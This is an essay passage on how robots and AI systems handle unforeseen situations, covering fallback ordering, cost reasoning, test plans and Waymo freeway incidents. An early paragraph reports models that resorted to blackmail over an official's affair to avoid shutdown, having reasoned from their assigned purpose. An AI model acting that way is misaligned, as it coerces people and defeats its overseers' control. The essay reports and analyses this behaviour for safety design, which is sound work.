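Training towards a test can still sometimes improve behaviour outside it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery, and tune each method on several benchmarks. The best methods also reduced the failure on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in multi-turn audits, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Tuning on several benchmarks probably makes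 it harder for a method to succeed through a narrow trick. However, researchers had already described these failures well, which isn't true of a case nobody thought of, such as an unexpected shut door.

Reasons can also mislead an agent. Some of the models that chose blackmail did so by reasoning from a purpose in their instructions. One had the task of serving American interests and decided that, because a shutdown would end its ability to do so, it was justified in using an official's affair against him. After the advice training, a model in the same scenario considered blackmail, rejected it as a betrayal of basic ethics, and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision by the company. A cart that knows only that medicine must reach the ward could similarly justify pushing the door, so it also needs to know the limits on that purpose.

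### The patrol cars on Interstate 280

On November 6, 2026, California Highway Patrol officers held back traffic on Interstate 280 in the San Francisco area to clear debris from the road. They used a *traffic break*, or rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across the lanes so that nobody passes. Potter describes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* how a driverless Waymo taxi edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the taxi went back to waiting with the other traffic.

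Ordinary driving includes many situations similar to this one, but copying what drivers do in many of them would be wrong here. Drivers usually overtake a slow vehicle if the next lane is free, and they pass a patrol car at the roadside, though with care. Only the purpose of the manoeuvre, which is to keep traffic away from whatever lies ahead, explains why a driver shouldn't go through an open gap.

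People can work out on the spot what to do in an unfamiliar situation. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls encountering a traffic break after moving to California, not knowing they existed. Hogan was confused, but saw officers swerving with their lights on, slowed down and stayed behind them. Hogan also warns that a car that gets this wrong could slip through onto a stretch of road that workers or police believe is closed.

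The video can't show whether the taxi's software misread the patrol cars or recognised them and drew the wrong conclusion, so the incident doesn't prove that Waymo's cars rely on precedent. The other fallbacks might have offered little help. The Highway Patrol told reporters that it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident. A remote helper, if the car had asked one, would probably have had to interpret the scene from the car's own cameras.

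California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Waymo's cars posed an "imminent hazard", Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV based that finding on repeated entries into construction zones, including three cars that drove into a closed part of Route 101 the day before the roadblock. The DMV also cited the roadblock. Before it lifts the ban, it wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo has stopped freeway rides in every city.

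A related failure led to a recall that month. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision that happened after a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. If a car obeys only the officers it can see, it has a precedent for resuming normal driving at that moment, whereas a driver who understands why the officer is there assumes the officer still controls the junction.

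Waymo finished updating its software for such junctions on November 6, the day of the roadblock. Hogan expects the company to solve these social situations one at a time, through recalls. That may work for situations that recur, but only after each has gone wrong somewhere.

### When acting on a reading is worth the risk

Suppose the cart's best reading of a new situation is wrong with probability p, acting on a wrong reading costs H, and waiting for help costs W. Acting is the better choice if

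$$pH < W.$$

If W is ten minutes, going round by the other lift is worth trying even if the reading is as likely to be wrong as right, because a mistake loses the cart only five minutes, including the trip back. Forcing the door might break a fire seal or hit someone behind it. If the hospital counts that harm as equal to 1,000 lost minutes, the cart would need to be more than 99% sure of its reading before forcing the door. Extending the demonstrations is therefore easiest to justify where a porter could quickly undo the result.

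The designer can estimate H and W in advance, but p depends on the cart's own unreliable estimates. For the gravest harms, no estimate of p is trustworthy enough, which is a good argument for a few firm rules like those Askell and colleagues keep. One can be "Never force a fire door", whatever reason the cart infers for the door being shut.

Agreement among different readings is better evidence that p is small than high confidence in any one of them. The patrol cars might have been holding traffic back for debris, for an accident, or to slow drivers before a blind corner. A driver needn't know which, because staying behind them is right in every case. The readings should draw on different information, though, such as a porter's stated reason and the building's fire plan, rather than come from several networks trained on the same 100 runs.

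Sometimes W is the large number. A car in a live freeway lane, or a cart in an escape route during a fire, may have no safe way to wait, so even a doubtful reading can be worth acting on. Waiting can also be unsafe halfway through some tasks. Askell and colleagues give the example of a surgeon with doubts, who should decline an operation beforehand rather than abandon it midway.

The cart may also be able to take actions that are right under every plausible explanation. At the fire door, the plausible explanations are a drill, a real fire and a faulty door. In all three cases, the cart shouldn't push the door or stand in front of it, so it can check behind itself and back up to a spot that the fire officer has approved for parking. It can let a porter decide whether to use the other lift, which would be fine during a repair but dangerous in a fire.

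## Putting the fallbacks in order and testing them

At the shut fire door, the cart can carry on, stop or ask a porter. The hospital can rank these options by how bad it expects the outcome of each to be. But the ranking depends on guesses about a state the hospital has no data on, so it also has to test which option the cart takes and what happens afterwards.

### Ranking by expected cost

All the figures in this example are invented. Costs are in minutes of delay, and serious harm counts as 1,000 minutes. If an option has a certain cost c and a probability p of serious harm, its expected cost is

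$$c + 1{,}000\,p.$$

If harm carries a penalty of 1,000, carrying on has an expected penalty of 40, because it has a 4% chance of harm and no fixed penalty. Stopping has a fixed penalty of 5 and a 1% chance of harm, for a total of 15. Asking has a fixed penalty of 2 and a 0.5% chance of harm, for a total of 7, so the cart should ask.

This assumes that the porter answers promptly. If the porter is overloaded, the cart waits where it stopped and incurs the full penalty for stopping plus the penalty for calling, 17 in total. Stopping without calling then has a lower penalty, 15. If the cart assigns probability b to the porter being overloaded, the average penalty for calling is 7 + 10b, which is less than 15 as long as b is below 80%. A cart that meets one shut door should therefore nearly always call. If a drill has shut every door in the building, b should be close to 1, but the cart can't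 infer that from its own camera. Showing each cart the length of the porter's queue would easily solve this.

The ranking is not very sensitive to how heavily harm is weighted, since asking a porter who answers promptly ranks first whenever harm is counted as equivalent to more than about 57 minutes of lost time. It is much more sensitive to the probabilities. Asking becomes worse than stopping if asking has a chance of harm above 1.3% instead of 0.5%, and worse than carrying on if carrying on has less than a 0.7% chance of harm.

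These probabilities are also the hardest inputs to estimate in an unseen state, whereas the hospital can measure delays and answer times in advance. The risk of carrying on is the hardest of them to estimate, because no run includes a shut door and the cart's network can only extrapolate. The risk of stopping depends on why the door is shut, which the camera doesn't show. The risk of asking depends on how often porters misjudge a picture like this one.

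A worst-case rule avoids some of these guesses, but only if the designer defines the worst case carefully. Any of the three options could end in serious harm, so a cart that compared only the worst outcomes would find totals of 1,000, 1,005 and 1,002, and would carry on. It makes more sense to compare the expected costs under each plausible explanation for the door. The figures below split the earlier probabilities between two explanations, with a 5% chance of a real fire.

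| Option | Cost if drill or fault | Cost if real fire | Expected cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Carry on | 20 | 420 | 40 |
| Stop | 14 | 34 | 15 |
| Ask | 4 | 64 | 7 |

In a fire, asking is riskier than stopping because a porter who sees only a grey panel may tell the cart to go on. A cart following the worst-case rule would stop, since stopping has the lowest figure in the fire column, 34. A cart minimising expected cost would also stop if the chance of fire were above 25%. The 100 runs can't show whether the chance is anywhere near that, but the hospital's fire log probably can. Without such outside evidence, the worst-case rule is easier to defend.

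### Sequences that researchers have built

Few designers calculate costs while the robot is running. Most fix an order beforehand, and they disagree about what should come first.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) makes stopping the first fallback. The robot considers a set of candidate actions, and a safety check with no learned parts rejects any that would cause a collision or leave the robot unable to brake in time. If the check rejects every candidate, the robot stops. It then reverses along its recent path, searches a larger and more varied set of candidates, and finally calls a human operator. Stopping can come first because the check keeps the robot in states from which it can brake. That guarantee covers only hazards in the robot's map and physical model, so a transparent obstacle that the depth sensor misses could defeat it. The check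 also doesn't detect novelty, so it would pass a cart parked across an escape route unless somebody had marked the spot as forbidden.

They tested the system in simulation, with 600 attempts at household tasks for each version.

| Version | Success | Collision | Stuck | Human intervention | Fallback used |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 21% | 0% |
| Safety check added | 55% | 4% | 17% | 15% | 11% |
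| Learned ranking of actions added | 59% | 9% | 10% | 16% | 0% |
| Both added | 62% | 3% | 9% | 12% | 8% |

Most of the reduction in collisions comes from the check, but used alone it also left the robot stuck more often. The full system's three-point lead in success over learned ranking alone could be chance. Zhong and colleagues tested only one order of fallbacks (stop, reverse, replan, call), so their results don't show that it is the best. They propose reporting how often the robot reaches each step but give only the total. They have not run their planned offline test of whether the learned ranking picks better actions than the policy's first choice, or tried the system on a real robot.

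In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2025), the robot arm first pauses in case the problem goes away, as when a person's hand briefly covers a door handle. It then moves slightly, which may also clear a false alarm, and finally restarts from a position that has led to success before. The sequence raised success rates on two real arms when something unusual happened, though the arms sometimes began a recovery they didn't need. It does not end by asking a human for help, and it assumes that nothing irreversible has happened. Wang and colleagues' four-legged robot instead moves first and halts only as a last resort.

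One direct comparison favours retreating over holding still. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared four fallbacks using the same alarm settings. Holding still cut task success by 28 to 30 percentage points relative to retreating, with no measurable gain in safety. Two methods that changed the policy's command as little as possible raised the hazard rate by 9 to 33 points. A robot arm can usually retreat into space it has just left, but the hospital cart could back into a nurse who has stepped behind it. The result is a reason to test retreat in the hospital before adopting it.

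### Choosing a backup by severity

A robot in the middle of a flip can't use stopping as its first fallback. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) studies how to tell whether a humanoid's emergency stop would work from its present state. Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, give a humanoid two backups. It can abandon the flip and try to land on its feet, or it can fall in a way that protects its head and hands.

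Fifty times a second, one network estimates the chance that the robot can continue for another second without falling, and another estimates the same chance for the feet-first landing. The robot continues while the first estimate is above 0.2. Below that, it tries to land on its feet if the second estimate is above 0.87, and otherwise takes the protective fall. It can switch from the landing to the protective fall, but not back. The researchers chose these thresholds to keep false alarms at or below 1%.

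They then disturbed a simulated robot during front flips.

| Backups available | Flip completed | Fell | Head hit the ground |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 62.1% | 37.9% | 27.7% |
| Feet-first landing | 59.6% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Protective fall | 59.6% | 40.4% | 2.0% |
| Both | 59.6% | 26.1% | 1.6% |

The robot falls much less often with only the feet-first landing than with both backups, but its head hits the ground more often and much harder. If a fall counts as 1 unit of harm and a blow to the head adds k, having both backups does less harm overall once k is above about 5.5. The designer therefore has to decide how much weight to give each harm before deciding which sequence is better.

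On a real humanoid, the selected behaviour achieved its aim in 15 of 18 trials, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 59% to 96%. The robot succeeded in nine of the ten trials that ended with the feet-first landing, but in only one of the two where it went straight to the protective fall.

Ju and colleagues found that training the predictors on the states in which the robot would use them mattered more than the network design, the length of its memory and the choice of sensors combined. A network that chose between fallbacks at the hospital's fire door would lack that training, so it would be extrapolating, just like the policy it is meant to replace. Choosing by severity makes sense for failures the designer has simulated thousands of times, but for an unseen state, a fixed order that the fire officer has approved is safer.

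### A test plan for the cart

The hospital should withhold whole kinds of situation from training, because withholding random runs leaves similar runs in the record. For example, it can remove every run in which a bed blocks a lift, retrain both the policy and the detector, and check whether the detector raises an alarm when a bed blocks a lift. It can then repeat the test with other kinds of situation. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting a measurable target beforehand, such as a detection rate at a given false-alarm rate, and having independent testers verify the model.

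A small test is only weak evidence that the detector is reliable. If it catches a blocked lift in 20 out of 20 trials, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the miss rate is below 5% at the same confidence takes 59 trials without a miss.

The hospital needs four measurements, because each can look good while another is bad:

- how often the cart misses an unseen state
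- how often it raises a false alarm
- how often it uses each fallback
- how much harm follows the fallback

A cart that never moves has no collisions, so a low collision rate doesn't show that a robot can do its task. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, a robot that picked at random among the actions its safety check allowed collided less often than one that used learned ranking without a check (7% against 9%), but it succeeded only 31% of the time.

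We can combine these measurements using the invented costs from earlier. Suppose 180 of 1,000 deliveries each include one unseen state, and the detector misses 20% of these states and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other deliveries. The 36 misses cost 40 each, or 1,440. The 144 detections lead to questions that cost 7 each, or 1,008. The 41 false alarms cost 2 each, or 82. Each additional detection would save 33, so doubling the false alarms would be worthwhile if it caught at least three more unseen states, provided that the porters could handle the extra calls.

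To compare fallbacks fairly, the hospital should start each one from the same state. Ju and colleagues did this in simulation by reloading a state and running each behaviour from it. The hospital can instead stage the same shut door several times. It should keep recording until the corridor is clear and the medicine has arrived, because much of the harm can come later. During the San Francisco power cut, for example, Waymo's stopped cars delayed an ambulance.

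*RoboRecover* (2026), a benchmark of how robots recover after going off course, suggests how much the choice of policy could matter. On one set of tasks, the best single policy recovered in 59.5% of cases, but in 95.6% of cases at least one policy recovered. A real robot can't achieve the higher figure, because it comes from picking the best policy for each case after seeing the results. Some of those successes may also have been luck.

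The last test has to involve every cart at once. Waymo reports that asking for confirmation at dark traffic signals worked in smaller power cuts, so a test with a few cars would probably have passed. The hospital should shut every fire door with all ten carts out and the usual number of porters on duty. It should record the longest wait and whether the carts block one another, then repeat the test with the porters' connection cut. Smith warns at Stanford CIS that a system that treats each vehicle as independent may have difficulty clearing such a jam.

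### Situations nobody thought of

The designer can only withhold kinds of situation they have thought of, such as blocked lifts. The test therefore measures how the detector handles surprises the designer could name, which may be easier than the others. Suppose the hospital withholds ten kinds and the detector catches all of them. At 95% confidence, it could still miss up to 26% of kinds. That limit assumes the ten are a random sample of what the cart will meet, but they are limited to what the designer could imagine and stage.

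Imagined cases can also give a different ranking from natural ones. In *RoboRecover*, the robot model π0.5 did best on deviations that people had constructed or caused by disturbing the robot's actions, while another model, Cosmos-Policy, did best on natural ones. A hospital that chose its recovery policy using only staged cases might choose the wrong one.

It helps to have outsiders, such as night porters or cleaners, invent some of the tests, and to keep a few hidden from the designers. Once a designer has adjusted the detector to catch blocked lifts, a blocked lift no longer tests how it responds to something new. But testing before launch can't cover everything. In August 2026, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* reported that the company's cars, by then in 15 US cities, were still meeting situations they had no scripted response for.

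The hospital therefore has to keep measuring after launch. Suppose the carts raise 60 genuine alarms in a month, and 12 of them involve a kind of situation that appears only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of the next alarms will involve a new kind of situation. This estimate excludes anything the detector missed, so someone should also review a random sample of deliveries without alarms. If 300 of these contain no missed unseen state, probably fewer than 1% of all deliveries without alarms contain one.

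### Adding resolved cases to the demonstrations

Each time a porter resolves an alarm, the hospital gains an example that the original runs lacked. Zhong and colleagues' design saves everything the robot observed whenever it calls an operator, so developers can add the case to the training data. The cart should also save the question, the answer, what the porter could see and how many calls were waiting.

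Only the porter's decisions belong among the demonstrations. If the cart stopped by default in front of a fire door and someone wheeled it away, training on the stop would teach the policy to park there, as if a porter had chosen to.

Hodge and colleagues recommend finding out why a new situation arose and what it requires before adding it to the data, then updating the system's specification and safety case. *Physical AI* likewise treats a retrained model as a candidate that needs validation before release. For the cart, this means retraining the policy and the detector together and repeating the earlier tests, so that the detector doesn't stop flagging new situations before the policy can handle them.

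A mistaken answer is much more dangerous once the cart reuses it. Suppose porters answer wrongly 1% of the time, and the cart will meet 200 similar doors. If it asks every time, it will act wrongly about twice on average. If it stores the first answer and never asks again, the average is still two, but there is a 1% chance that it acts wrongly at all 200 doors, because no later answer can correct the first. If it asks three times and stores the majority answer, the chance of storing a wrong one falls to about 0.03%, as long as the porters' errors are independent.

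Hurried answers need particular care because porters are most rushed when many carts meet the same new situation. The cart can act on such an answer once, but the hospital should review it before any cart reuses it.

The absence of an accident is poor evidence that an answer was right. In the Austin school bus case, the remote helper's wrong answer didn't lead to a crash, and other drivers passed the bus too. If a system had learned from the helper's answer, the outcome and the surrounding traffic, all three would have favoured passing the next bus. It isn't known whether Waymo's cars reuse answers this way.

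Wrong examples can also make unseen states harder to detect. Hodge and colleagues describe a comparison of 20 detection methods in which unreliable labels in the training data clearly reduced performance. Many of the methods could not tell new examples from familiar ones that the model had misclassified.

Even a reviewed correction needs testing in use. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), Waymo had notified regulators a month before the Austin incident that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software, after reports of its cars passing stopped school buses. Austin's school district reported another case two days after the incident. After the hospital adds the fire door to its demonstrations, it should shut that door and similar ones again and watch what the carts do.
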